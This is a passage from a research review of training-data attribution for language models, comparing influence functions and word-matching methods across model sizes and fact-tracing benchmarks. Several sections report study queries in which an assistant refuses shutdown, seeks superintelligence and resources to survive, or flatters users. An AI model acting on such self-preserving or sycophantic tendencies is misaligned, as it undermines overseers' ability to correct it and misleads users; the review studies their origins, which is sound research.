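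The explanation is probably that the plain products mostly reflected features that nearly all texts share, while the correction exposed what was distinctive about the query. In a small model, what is distinctive may be little more than the query's wording. With the same correction, the 52-billion-parameter model's top documents for the shutdown reply were related to the reply by theme, so EK-FAC does not always favour shared words. EK-FAC also agreed better than plain products with the quantity that influence functions approximate, and plain products found fewer word matches. Crude curvature estimates are therefore unlikely to explain the small model's word matches. Still, Grosse and colleagues published this comparison for only two queries and one model, and keyword counts can't distinguish a text about inflation from one that merely mentions it.

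### What length normalization changes

A document's gradient adds up contributions from all its positions, so long or surprising documents tend to have large gradients and can score highly even when they only weakly resemble the query. LESS avoids this by using cosine similarity, which divides the dot product of the two gradients by their norms.

Suppose two documents, one with 4 positions and the other with 100, each match the query at one position. If every position contributes a gradient of length 1, and these gradients are at right angles to one another, the length of their sum is the square root of the number of positions, which is 2 for the short document and 10 for the long one. If the query's gradient also has length 1, the dot product is 1 for both documents, but the cosine is 0.5 for the short one and 0.1 for the long one. Normalization therefore favours short texts made up mostly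 of matching material over long ones that happen to contain a matching phrase. BM25's length adjustment has a similar effect.

Grosse and colleagues summed the loss over tokens instead of averaging it, but they compared stretches of text of equal length, so averaging would not have changed their rankings. Cosine similarity could have, because texts of equal length can still differ in how surprising they are. Cosine similarity also doesn't measure influence, because it divides by the size of the gradient. A long and surprising story about a machine that refuses to be switched off may change a model more than a one-line version would, and dividing by the gradient's size removes that difference.

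## Scans of pretraining data for influential documents

The claim that larger models learn from more abstractly related documents comes mainly from Grosse and colleagues. They compared four research models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters, and searched at least 10 million stretches of pretraining text for each query. Some queries were one-line facts or famous quotations, and others were longer replies an AI assistant had given to users, including its refusal to be shut down.

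### The same queries at two sizes

For most of the longer replies, the influential documents differed greatly between the smallest and largest models. The table shows documents the researchers chose, with the influence of each in brackets.

| Query | 810 million parameters | 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant rejects a deal between its "helpfulness" and "harmlessness" modules as "a race to the bottom" | A comment on parody and misinformation that uses the phrase "a race to the bottom" (0.681) | An article on designing safe objectives for a cleaning robot (0.126) |
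| The assistant jokes that Justin Bieber is prime minister of Canada and has made Nickelback the official government band | A post about remixing a Nickelback song (2.570) | A spoof in which Brexit splits a Scottish island into rival states (0.096) |
| Natalia sells clips to 48 friends, then half as many the next month | A court document about the clips that hold up a lift (0.411) | An explanation, with worked sums, of why your friends tend to have more friends than you do (0.081) |
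| Python code for a binary search, with single letters as variable names | A text that repeats the letters A, B and C (0.149) | A binary search in Java with ordinary variable names (0.015) |
| A "superintelligent" agent's plan for making paperclips | The word "paper", repeated hundreds of times (0.910) | An essay on whether self-aware machines would hide their abilities (0.075) |

The binary search is the clearest of these cases because the researchers had removed the informative names from the query, so the Java program resembles it mainly in what the code does. In the Bieber case, the contrast extends beyond the documents in the table. All of the small model's top 50 documents contained keywords from the joke, such as "Nickelback" or "ball-in-a-cup", while the large model's top 50 contained political satire, fake news and parodies of public figures. English documents also had more influence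 on Korean and Turkish versions of two queries in larger models.

The table sometimes shows a lower-ranked document instead of the top one. For the large model, the researchers showed the second document for the clips problem, the third for the binary search and the fourth for the paperclips, because these made better illustrations. The documents they skipped were mostly still related, and included a trigonometry lesson, a sorting program and a review of a game about an AI that turns the universe into paperclips.

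In every row, the small model's document has a score 5 to 27 times that of the large model's document, so one more copy of a text changes the large model less. We would expect this if more documents contributed to each of its replies. But a large model may also have less to learn from any single text, because it already predicts most of the words well.

The large model's top ten documents for the shutdown reply are a mixed group. Four feature a talking machine or program: the scene with Hal, which ranks first; a list of chatbot replies; one with a household AI that locks its owner in; and one with a robot visitor from space that answers questions online. Two more are about survival. In one, a man dying of thirst meets a snake, and in the other, aliens question a narrator while deciding whether to wipe out humanity. The remaining four are a dialogue about two-dimensional beings, a polemic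 about US policy on jihadism, a story about a dealer who never got paid for a truck, and an argument that the state cannot force anyone to donate bone marrow.

Some of these documents also share phrases with the reply, so the list reflects wording as well as theme. The alien story contains "continue existing", the polemic contains "continuation of" and the bone-marrow argument contains "do not consent". Hal's "I enjoy working with human beings" is close to the assistant's "I enjoy living and learning". The list is still far more thematic than the small model's, in which a typical entry is a news report that an Israeli coalition has "no right to continue existing".

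### Facts and famous quotations

Model size made much less difference for simple facts. For the query "Inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index", the documents shown for the smallest and largest models both stated this fact. The top 100 documents for such queries often contained the information needed to complete the sentence, whatever the model's size.

The researchers also tested six famous passages, including the opening of *Anna Karenina* and part of the Gettysburg Address. In every model, the 100 most influential documents all contained text nearly identical to the passage. So the largest model also depends on exact wording when the completion is a fixed string. How abstract the influential documents are depends on the query as well as the model. A single sycophantic reply could show both patterns, with a stock compliment traced to exact matches and the praise after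 it traced to documents that share only a theme.

### Influence by layer

EK-FAC treats each layer separately, so Grosse and colleagues could see where in the network a document had its influence. Across the top 500 documents for each of 50 queries, influence in the largest model was spread almost evenly over the layers on average, but individual queries differed. For simple facts and memorized quotations, the influence was mostly in the upper layers, near the output. For arithmetic, code and translation, it was mostly in the middle layers. For role-playing replies, it was also mostly in the middle, with some at both ends.

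They then re-ranked the 10,000 most influential documents for a query, using only the lower, middle or upper third of the layers. One query was a reply in which the assistant declared that it wanted to become superintelligent and gather resources "in order to survive and thrive". The top document for the upper layers was a management text about companies that "survive and thrive" in a changing market. For the middle layers, it was an essay explaining why a machine with a goal would disable its own off switch. A piece of futurology containing the word "superintelligent" ranked highly for the lower layers. For the inflation query, the top document for the middle layers discussed several economic indicators without naming the Consumer Price Index, which the top documents for the upper and lower layers named.

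As with the output matrix, a ranking from the upper layers alone could therefore consist mostly of word matches, even for a large model. But influence in the middle layers is not always thematic. In the 810-million-parameter model, most of the influence on some role-playing replies was also in the middle layers, yet the top documents for these replies were largely word matches.

### Replies in the role of a dangerous AI

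In three of the queries (the shutdown reply, the paperclip plan and the reply about becoming superintelligent), an early version of the assistant played an AI with dangerous or self-preserving goals. For the last two, the largest model's top documents were almost all articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Several discussed the "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment about an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. The document displayed for the small model's reply about superintelligence was about the video game Minecraft, where players must "gather resources, survive and defend" themselves.

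Grosse and colleagues interpret this as imitation at a high level of abstraction. They found no nearly identical sentences in the training data, although their word-based search would probably have caught any. They think the model learned partly from examples of such behaviour and partly from explicit descriptions of how certain kinds of agents behave. The text about the man with the snake suggests that the examples need not involve machines.

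An essay warning that machines will resist being switched off can make a model more likely to write a reply in which a machine resists, even though no machine in the essay does so. A developer trying to train out resistance to shutdown would miss such essays by searching only for defiant dialogue. But the influence scores come from pretrained models, so they don't show whether such essays shape a finished assistant.

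### A filter for concentrated influence

The lists that Grosse and colleagues display have also passed through a filter. A document's gradient is a sum over its positions, so its influence can be split into a share for each token. The researchers noticed that documents with nearly all their influence on a handful of tokens often looked irrelevant. They measured this concentration as

$$\frac{\sqrt{\sum_t a_t^2}}{\sum_t |a_t|}$$

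where aₜ is the share of token t. The ratio is 1 if a single token has all the influence, and 1/√n if n tokens have equal shares. Unless they stated otherwise, the researchers displayed only documents with a ratio of at most 2/3. Influence split equally between two tokens gives 0.71, so they would skip that document. With three tokens the ratio is 0.58, and they would keep it.

This filter is most likely to remove documents that match on one rare word, which is the purest form of lexical influence. The researchers don't know whether such documents reflect errors in the algorithm or real influence. If the influence is real, the displayed lists make the models look less dependent on shared words than they are.

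For a query about inflation, the filter made the small model's sources look more informative than the raw ranking did. The researchers hired crowdworkers to summarize the top six unfiltered documents for seven queries and three model sizes. For the inflation query, the small model's six scored between 0.151 and 0.190. The document displayed for that query explains the Consumer Price Index and scored only 0.122, so the filter had presumably removed all six. According to the workers, all six mentioned inflation, but only one referred to the index.

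The workers' summaries also provide a check on the effect of size. The table counts how many of the six documents fit each description.

| Query | Documents that, according to the summaries, … | 810 million | 6.4 billion | 52 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How inflation is measured | name the Consumer Price Index | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| The first US president | name George Washington | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Pay for 50 minutes of babysitting | contain a calculation or maths problem | 0 | 5 | 4 |
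| Binary search | are clearly program code | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| The deal between modules | discuss AI | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The contrast between small and large models is plain in the raw lists for arithmetic and code, so the filter did not create it. But the trend did not hold for the query about the first president, where the smallest model's documents were the most relevant. For the remaining two queries, about where a bullet would go without gravity and who took the Ring to Mount Doom, the smallest model's documents were about as relevant as the largest model's. One of the smallest model's documents contained the bullet question word for word, while the 6.4-billion-parameter model's list for that question included two texts about rowing machines. The workers did not see the shutdown reply or the Bieber joke, so the filter's effect on those two lists is unknown.

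The workers' judgments of relevance should also be treated with caution. They were told in their instructions that the documents may have influenced a chatbot and that some connections might be subtle. They saw no randomly chosen documents for comparison, and some were generous in guessing at connections. One suggested that JavaScript code might be connected to the babysitting problem because both contained dollar signs.

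### Searching by shared words first

Most of these results come from a scan that did not preselect documents by their words. As an alternative, Grosse and colleagues tried a filter that kept only the 10,000 texts that best matched the query's words. It used TF-IDF, the family of word-matching formulas that includes BM25. Their version scored each document by which of the query's tokens it contained, giving more weight to rare tokens and ignoring how often each one occurred in the document.

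This filter can discard thematic documents early, so its results can't show whether influence depends on shared words or shared meaning. The final list would be full of word matches even if influence depended only on meaning. Comparisons between queries are also less reliable, because when two replies have different influential documents, the model may have learned the replies from different sources, or the word search may have retrieved different candidates.

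The same bias helps when looking for copied text, since a copy must share words with the original. Apart from famous quotations and similar passages, the researchers found no case where the assistant had copied a whole sentence or the flow of ideas in a whole paragraph.

The researchers also estimated that, for most queries, they would have to scan about 5 million random texts to find ten that scored as high as the ten best from the word search. The word search covered only 10,000 texts, so it was about 500 times as efficient at finding the highest scores. This estimate used the 52-billion-parameter model, so high word overlap goes with high influence even in that model. The shared words may not be the cause, though, since texts that share rare words usually share a subject too.

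### Limits of the comparison

Several other features of the study weaken the claim about scale. The researchers chose the queries by hand, and they mostly judged by eye whether a document was related by theme. They searched only part of the pretraining data and expect that they missed documents more influential than those they found. Their scores also leave out anything the models learned through attention or the embeddings.

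Another problem is that a larger, fine-tuned model wrote the assistant's replies. The 810-million-parameter model might never have produced a joke about Bieber's underground fight clubs. When a model assigns a text very low probability, its prediction errors are large, and a shared rare token then has a large effect on measured influence. The small model's word matches may therefore partly reflect its inability to give such answers. The comparison would then be one of competence as much as size. The researchers suspect that the small model's weaker ability in maths and code explains why influence for those queries had no clear pattern across its layers.

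A fairer test would use answers that each model can produce reliably.

### Problems that share a procedure

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model had 40 reasoning questions, all of types it solved at least 80 percent of the time. Twenty were about the slope of a line through two points and were the same for both models. The other 20 were two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, for the smaller model and linear equations for the larger one. Each model also had 40 factual questions, half of which it answered correctly.

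The completions came from fine-tuned versions of the same two models. The researchers then used EK-FAC to score 5 million pretraining documents for every query. Each document had 512 tokens, for a total of about 2.5 billion. To check the method, they fine-tuned a small model, GPT-2, with and without its most influential documents. Removing the top 300 raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, to 23.05, compared with 22.15 after removing 300 at random.

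The researchers first compared the influence scores of all 5 million documents, not just the top-ranked ones. A document that helps with one slope problem should also help with the next if the model has learned a procedure, but should be no more likely than any other to do so if the model looks up a memorized answer to each problem. For three of the four combinations of model and task, a document's influence on one problem strongly predicted its influence on another of the same type, as expected if the model had learned a procedure. Scores for different types of problem were mostly uncorrelated, as were most scores for different factual questions.

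The correlation between the maths problems could have come from similar wording, since slope questions all look alike. Ruis and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with questions that resembled each other just as much but required no reasoning, and these mostly showed no correlation. But they found that the layout of the reasoning steps explained some of the original correlation, which fits the strong effect of answer format on gradients.

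Next, they looked for the answers in the top 500 documents for each query. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they found answers to 55 percent of the factual questions but to only two of the reasoning problems, and both of those answers were split across several documents. For the 35-billion-parameter model, they found answers to 30 percent of the factual questions and none of the reasoning problems. The larger model's factual questions were more obscure, such as the year a particular library opened, so the fall from 55 to 30 percent is weak evidence about the effect of scale.

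The absence of an answer from the top 500 documents is informative only if the answer appears elsewhere in the sample. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems, the researchers found documents elsewhere in the sample that contained the result of a step, such as 7 − 4 = 3, but had too little influence to reach the top 500. This is good evidence against simple retrieval. The evidence is weaker for slopes and equations, where the researchers found only three such steps in total. The model might still rely on rare documents outside the sample that contain the full answer. The researchers consider this unlikely, partly because the highly ranked documents were so relevant.

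Many of those documents demonstrated the method, such as a JavaScript function that computes a slope as (y2 − y1) / (x2 − x1) and a multiple-choice question about the same formula. Documents like these appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. The larger model's top 100 lists included 8 different documents of this kind, compared with 18 for the smaller model, so the same few recurred across questions. The correlations were also strongest for the larger model's slope problems. These results agree with the claim that larger models generalize more, but the difference between these two models is much smaller than the one between the models with 810 million and 52 billion parameters. Documents that teach a method already rank near the top at 7 billion parameters, at least on problems the model can solve.

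The results distinguish documents that describe a procedure from documents that contain the answer more clearly than they distinguish shared meaning from shared words. A page that explains how to calculate slopes will usually contain the word "slope" and the same symbols as the model's working. The control questions show that similar wording among the queries is not enough to produce the correlation, but they do not show whether a document would keep its influence if it were rewritten without the shared words.

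It is also unclear whether the models rely on a wider range of documents for reasoning than for facts. For each unit of information in the completion, individual documents usually had less influence on reasoning than on facts, and the total influence varied less between queries. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models reason from a more general set of documents. Yet in the larger model, the top documents held a bigger share of the total influence for reasoning than for facts, which suggests the opposite. The researchers suspect that this result may be noise. In the reasoning query with the most concentrated influence, the top document was unrelated to the question.

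With a similar control, comparing influence scores across queries could test whether sycophancy is a single trait. If the scores correlated across flattering replies about poems, business plans and exam essays, but not across honest replies in the same format, the model would probably have learned to flatter from a common set of documents. If they correlated equally in both groups, the format alone might explain the correlation.

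### Influence by topic and format

In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue that scores for individual documents may be too noisy for questions about broad abilities, so they added up influence over large groups of documents instead. They sorted part of the training data of OLMo3-7B, an open model, into 576 groups, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats. They then used TrackStar to measure how much each group contributed to the model's results on four benchmarks. One benchmark tested reasoning and another tested knowledge in social subjects, and the other two did the same for science and maths.

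Social and scientific reasoning drew on clearly different parts of the corpus, and the contrast was sharper for reasoning than for knowledge. The researchers checked this with machine unlearning, which is further training meant to remove what a model learned from certain text. Making the model unlearn literature, a topic with high influence on social reasoning, hurt performance on the social reasoning benchmark more than random baselines from within the topic did. Unlearning had similarly selective effects in two other open models, although which groups mattered differed between models trained on different corpora.

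If a model learns from literature how people react to one another, it could plausibly learn social traits such as flattery there too, but Matlin and colleagues did not test this. Their grouping by topic and format also can't separate shared meaning from shared words, since each topic has its own vocabulary and each format its own stock phrases.

### Data that builds internal mechanisms

A document can also matter because it helps build a mechanism that the model later uses on entirely different text. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, traced such mechanisms by using influence functions to measure effects on the performance of one component of the network instead of on a completion's log-probability. They computed gradients only for that component's parameters.

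They concentrated on induction heads, which are parts of the attention system that continue repeated patterns. If "Mara Lind" appeared earlier in a text and "Mara" appears again, an induction head makes "Lind" more likely. The most influential training texts were full of repetition. They included XML files, documents in the typesetting language LaTeX, database rows and a string of gibberish that repeated "Aczg".

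Chen and colleagues tested this by retraining four small models, with 14 million to 160 million parameters, and changing the data only during the stretch of training when the heads appear. Ignoring the most influential texts, at most 10 percent of the total, delayed the heads or held them back. Repeating those texts made the heads appear sooner. Ignoring or repeating randomly chosen texts had little effect. The models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt rose and fell with the heads.

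The heads ended up about equally strong whether the researchers removed the influential texts or repeated them. The heads developed to some extent even when the researchers ignored a random 95 percent of the data. The top 10 percent of texts contributed up to half of the total influence, but they mainly determined how soon the heads emerged. A trait could behave the same way, so removing the documents with the most influence on sycophancy might delay it rather than prevent it.

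These texts had their effect through repetition, a feature of their format that neither a keyword search nor a search by theme is designed to find. Training texts could influence a reply in similarly indirect ways. For example, a model may need induction heads to repeat a user's opinion back to them, in which case XML files would have contributed to its sycophancy. They would have contributed equally to its ability to copy a phone number correctly, so removing them would be a poor way to make the model more honest.

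The researchers also applied the method to two larger models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, but did not retrain them. They report that the top texts for both showed linguistic and semantic patterns. This might be another sign that influence becomes more abstract as models grow, but the evidence comes from reading examples.

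## Fact-tracing benchmarks where word matching wins

Fact tracing is the task of finding training passages that contain a fact the model has output. If a model outputs that Carleton College is in the United States, a reader can check whether a given passage contains that fact. A ranking of the documents that taught a model to resist being shut down can't be checked this way, because nobody knows which documents did. BM25, a word-matching method that doesn't use the model, usually does better at fact tracing than methods based on gradients.

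Most of the benchmarks report the mean reciprocal rank (MRR). For each fact, researchers take the rank of the first passage that states it, divide 1 by that rank, and average the results. If the first correct passage comes 1st for one fact, 4th for another and 20th for a third, the MRR is (1 + 0.25 + 0.05)/3 = 0.43. Some also report recall at 10, which can mean the share of facts with at least one correct passage in the top ten. In this example, it is two out of three, or 0.67.

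### The ftrace benchmark

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) built ftrace, the first quantitative benchmark for fact tracing, in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*. They took Wikipedia sentences labelled with the facts they express, blanked out the subject or object of each fact, and fine-tuned a language model with 580 million parameters to fill about 1.56 million of these gaps. The queries were template sentences about the same facts, such as "Mishal Husain works for ___". They tested queries that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards, to focus on facts it had learned during fine-tuning.

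They compared BM25 with two methods that use the model. TracIn measures how similar the gradients of the query and the training example are at several points during training, and adds up the results. The embedding method compares the model's internal states for the two texts. To save compute, both methods ranked only a few hundred candidates per query: all the correct sentences, BM25's top 100, 100 sentences with the same answer, and 100 random ones. This made the task easier for them than a full search, and BM25 still won:

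| Method | MRR |
|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.776 |
| Embedding method | 0.643 |
| TracIn, using versions of the model from pretraining | 0.624 |
| TracIn, using versions from fine-tuning | 0.486 |

Some of TracIn's mistakes came from matching words. For a query about which instrument the composer Kenneth Leighton plays, BM25's top three results were all versions of one sentence about a piano piece that won him a prize. TracIn's top three mentioned Leighton Park School, a priest called Kenneth Bray, and a church on Leighton Road. TracIn also worked best when the researchers restricted it to the input embedding layer, where only shared tokens contribute to the score. BM25 therefore won partly because it matches words better than TracIn does.

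Akyürek and colleagues also identified a problem they call saturation. Tokens that the model already predicts confidently have small gradients, so TracIn can hardly detect a sentence that states a fact the model has already learned. Testing only facts that the model initially got wrong doesn't fully solve this, because the model may already have given the right answer nearly the highest probability. Saturation may explain why TracIn did better with versions of the model from pretraining, when it had learned less.

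To avoid saturation, the researchers invented 5,000 entities and random facts about them. They also reduced word overlap by giving each entity four names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", and each relation two wordings. TracIn now had an MRR of 1.00, against 0.88 for BM25. Of the ten sentences each method ranked highest, 99.5 percent were correct for TracIn and 52 percent for BM25. The result doesn't show how much each change helped, because the researchers made both at once.

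### Stating a fact and moving the model

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues extended the task to pretraining in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024). They trained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of web text. They also developed TrackStar, the method that Matlin and colleagues later used to compare topics and formats. TrackStar leaves out the token embeddings, scales the compressed gradients to the same length, and gives less weight to whatever the queries have in common, such as their template.

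In their first test, each method searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for those that state a given fact. There were 5,415 facts, with an average of 2.5 correct sentences for each fact in the full collection. The researchers then measured influence separately with a "tail-patch" test. They took the finished model, trained it for a single step on one retrieved sentence, and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed. The score is the average change over the top ten sentences for each fact. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model:

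| Source of the sentences | MRR | Recall at 10 | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.773 | +0.41% |
| Gecko, a text-embedding model | 0.620 | 0.794 | +0.31% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.496 | +0.90% |
| Sentences labelled as stating the fact | – | – | +0.52% |

BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding statements of the fact, but the sentences TrackStar retrieved raised the probability of the answer 2.2 times as much. They also raised it more than the sentences that state the fact. The methods differed in the same way when they searched all 365 million passages of the pretraining data. BM25 had an MRR of 0.687 and a tail-patch score of +0.83%, compared with 0.338 and +2.11% for TrackStar.

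Finding passages that state a fact is therefore a different task from finding passages that make the model more likely to state it. BM25's high MRR shows that statements of a fact tend to share words with a query about it. It would show that influence depends on shared words only if models learned each fact mainly from passages that state it, and attribution is partly meant to test whether they do. Word matching isn't necessary for finding statements either, since Gecko, which compares embeddings, did about as well as BM25.

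The tail-patch test, however, favors gradient methods, because it measures the effect of one training step, which a product of gradients approximates. Like influence scores, it measures only what a passage can still add to the finished model, so a passage that taught the model a fact early in training may score low. Conversely, a passage that mentions Paris twenty times might score high just by making "Paris" a more likely answer to any question about cities.

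Retraining gives better evidence about what the model learned from. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, chose 50 facts from ftrace and counted 11,522 training examples that state at least one of them. They used several methods to select that many examples for removal, and retrained a 300-million-parameter model without each selection. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell compared with retraining on all the data. A relation is a type of fact, such as a person's employer.

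| How they chose the examples to remove | Share of fact-stating examples removed | Fall on the 50 facts | Fall on other facts with the same relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples that state the facts | 100% | 9 | 1 |
| BM25 | 76% | 15 | 2 |
| EK-FAC, standard version | 17% | 30 | 11 |
| EK-FAC, modified version | 28% | 46 | 14 |

Removing every labelled statement of the facts barely lowered the model's accuracy. Removing the examples that EK-FAC selected lowered it sharply, although they included less than a third of those statements. The first two rows rest on only three retrained models each, but the gap is so large that chance is unlikely to explain it. Some of the effect came from examples that teach how to answer a type of question in general, so accuracy also fell on other facts with the same relations. The labels may also miss some statements, and the model may have partly learned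 some of the facts in pretraining.

### What the influential passages contained

Chang and colleagues examined the passages that TrackStar retrieved from the pretraining data. For facts whose two names appear together in 100 to 1,000 passages, nearly 40 percent of the top ten passages stated the fact. Another 40 percent contained at least part of one of the names. Across all the facts, 62 percent of the top passages contained at least part of the answer.

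The passages that did not state the fact could still be relevant in several ways:

- **A shared name.** For the fact that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor who writes about human rights in Ethiopia.
- **The same relation.** For the fact that Disneyland takes its name from Walt Disney, the top passage explained that Gerlaw City takes its name from Robert Gerlaw.
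- **A clue to the answer.** For the fact that Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema's native language was Dutch, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam.
- **Repetition of the answer.** When the model wrongly gave "English" as the language of "Présent", one of the top passages repeated many times that an entry was available only in English.

Others were simply noise. For the fact that Cadillac began in Detroit, the top passage advertised a podcast about comics.

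These examples mix shared words with shared meaning. The match on "Alemayehu" is lexical, but an Ethiopian name is also a sensible reason to answer with an Ethiopian city. The Gerlaw passage shares the phrase "is named after" with the query, but it also shows that places often carry a person's surname. When a model hasn't learned a fact, its answer may have to rely on associations like these. Chang and colleagues found that partial matches were more common for rare facts, which fits that explanation.

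For the most common facts, those with at least 10,000 passages mentioning both names, fewer of the top passages also stated the fact. Saturation may be one cause, since the model probably learned these facts early. Some queries were also faulty, such as one asking which country "City" is in.

As models grew larger and trained for longer, TrackStar's MRR rose, so the influential passages were more likely to state the fact, though many did not even in the largest model. This complicates the claim that influence becomes less lexical with scale. A passage that states a fact normally contains the names in the query, so a better model's influential passages may share more rare words with the query. Chang and colleagues did not measure word overlap directly, but in Grosse and colleagues' scans, the shift towards thematic documents was also much weaker for simple facts than for longer replies.

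### Why rare names help word matching

A question about a fact usually contains a name, and BM25 weights rare names heavily. In a collection of 19.6 million sentences, a name that occurs in ten of them has a rarity weight of about 14.4, compared with 0.7 for a word that occurs in half of them, so one match on the name counts as much as about twenty matches on such common words. Few sentences contain the name, and the one that states the fact is likely to be among them.

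The labels can add to word matching's advantage. Chang and colleagues didn't count sentences that refer to someone only as "she", because these don't state the fact on their own. In Wikipedia summaries known to state a fact, they counted any sentence that contains some form of both names. They acknowledge that this biases the labels slightly towards word matches.

Word matching keeps its advantage when the wording changes, as long as the rare words stay. Yu and colleagues built the CATT benchmark by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model on invented knowledge. In one task, the model learned functions that each had a made-up name and always returned the same value. The queries used a phrase that the researchers had kept out of the documents about these functions. The researchers also added distractor documents that used that exact phrase but described other functions. BM25 still found nearly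 all the right documents, because each function's name appeared only in the documents about it.

In another task, the model learned rules for sorting objects into two queues. A query might ask about a "valise" with a red strap when the training documents mentioned only suitcases, bags and satchels. BM25 found all the right documents again, because no other rule used words such as "strap". EK-FAC found 5 to 32 percent of them, depending on how many documents described each rule.

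A sycophantic reply such as "Your poem is wonderful" consists of common words, with nothing as distinctive as a made-up function name for BM25 to match. No training passage states sycophancy the way a sentence states where a college is. The closest equivalents are examples of flattery and descriptions of flatterers, which need not share a rare word with the reply. BM25's success on facts is therefore a poor guide to how well it would find the sources of a trait.

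### How gradient methods lose the relevant words

Part of the gradient methods' poor performance on CATT had a technical cause related to saturation. If the model gives a token the probability p, the gradient of the standard loss for that token is

$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1-p)\;\nabla\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

The gradient on the right is for a different loss, the negative log-odds, and doesn't fade in the same way as p approaches 1. The two gradients differ by the factor (1 − p). Suppose a document contains the fact that a function returns 7, and the model has learned this and gives the token "7" a probability of 0.99. The factor for "7" is then 0.01. A word in the surrounding text with a probability of 0.2 has a factor of 0.8, so it can affect the document's score far more than the token that contains the fact.

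Yu and colleagues dropped the factor for the training documents and scored each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens instead of averaging over all of them. With these two changes, a plain gradient product found 100 percent of the correct documents in one test with distractors, up from 1 percent. On the sorting rules, it found only 47 percent, up from 7 percent.

The modified score no longer strictly estimates influence, because one more copy of a document has little effect through tokens the model already predicts. But it may better identify the documents the model learned from earlier. The retraining results on ftrace support this, since the modified version of EK-FAC chose examples whose removal hurt the model more. Most of that gain came from changing the loss, and keeping only the top ten tokens made little difference.

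### DATE-LM and harder tasks

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, made rare names less useful for word matching by teaching models false facts. They chose 20 common answers and replaced each with a wrong answer in half of its training examples. A model might learn, for instance, that caciocavallo, an Italian cheese, comes from Canada. The fine-tuned models sometimes made the same swap on new questions, answering, for example, that Pietro Ferrero died in Canada. The task was to find the altered examples behind such an answer. None of them mentions Ferrero's death, so his name doesn't help BM25, although the word "Canada" still might.

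The table gives recall at 50, which here measures how many of the altered examples each method ranked in its top 50.

| Method | Pythia, 1 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.305 | 0.236 | 0.313 |
| Similarity of internal states | 0.376 | 0.552 | 0.625 |
| Plain gradient product | 0.466 | 0.465 | 0.226 |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | 0.493 | 0.584 | 0.626 |

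BM25 lost to the cosine similarity of gradients on all three models, but beat the plain gradient product on the largest. On that model, comparing internal states worked as well as the best gradient method, so gradients were not essential. Cosine similarity had an even larger advantage in the retraining test. When the researchers removed the ten examples it ranked highest for each answer and retrained the largest model, the model gave the false answer to only 1 percent of the test questions, compared with 27 percent after removing BM25's choices.

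Jiao and colleagues also ran a smaller version of ftrace on the same models. BM25 was again best at retrieval, with a recall at 50 of 0.78 to 0.87, while no gradient method exceeded 0.26. Yet removing the top ten examples and retraining lowered accuracy more when the gradient method LESS had chosen them. The largest model then answered 29 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 39 percent when BM25 had chosen them. LESS had a recall of only 0.036 on that model, so it had found almost none of the examples that state the facts.

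The swapped answers resemble a trait more than ordinary facts do, because the model learns a tendency from many examples and applies it to new questions. But the swap is still tied to a particular word, and a trait such as sycophancy usually isn't.

Another task in DATE-LM comes closer to tracing a trait. The researchers hid fewer than 100 unsafe conversations among 10,000 ordinary ones and used attribution methods to find them, starting from other unsafe conversations. They scored each ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and below 0.01 for a random one. With Llama 3.2, LESS averaged 0.695 over three datasets. When the researchers added roughly 100 conversations in which the assistant refuses a harmful request, its score fell to 0.481. The score of a classifier trained to recognize unsafe content fell only from 0.827 to 0.817.

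The refusals cover much the same subjects as the unsafe conversations, but the assistant behaves in the opposite way. Shared meaning, in the sense of a shared theme, could therefore be as misleading as shared words. For example, a developer looking for the sources of sycophancy could retrieve conversations in which the assistant politely tells users that their poems need work.

The choice of query mattered even more. The queries in the tests above were unsafe replies from existing datasets. When Jiao and colleagues instead used unsafe replies written by the Pythia model itself, LESS's scores on two of the three datasets fell from 0.724 and 1.000 to below 0.01, no better than chance. They report this comparison for only one small model, but a developer who wants to explain a trait would normally start from the model's own replies.

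## Measuring and controlling for lexical overlap

Researchers can also rank the same documents by influence and by word matching, then count how often the two rankings agree. This doesn't require labels showing which documents the model learned a reply from, so it works for any reply, including a refusal to be shut down. If the rankings disagree, shared words can't explain the whole influence ranking, but something other than meaning might explain the rest.

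### How closely influence follows text similarity

Schoenegger and Roth made the broadest comparison. They fine-tuned seven base models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on each of five datasets: general instructions, maths, code, reading comprehension and fact tracing. For each of the 35 fine-tuned models, they scored 1,000 random training documents with 12 methods. Four methods used gradients, three the model's internal states, two embeddings from separate models, and three lexical overlap.

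The gradient scores were almost uncorrelated with the embedding scores. In a more lenient test, the researchers drew random pairs of documents and used one method's scores to predict which document another method would rank higher. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. Accuracy consistently exceeded 0.75 only between methods from the same family. Between families, it exceeded 0.65 only when a lexical method was paired with an embedding method. Even 0.65 is weak agreement, because the two methods order about a third of the document pairs differently.

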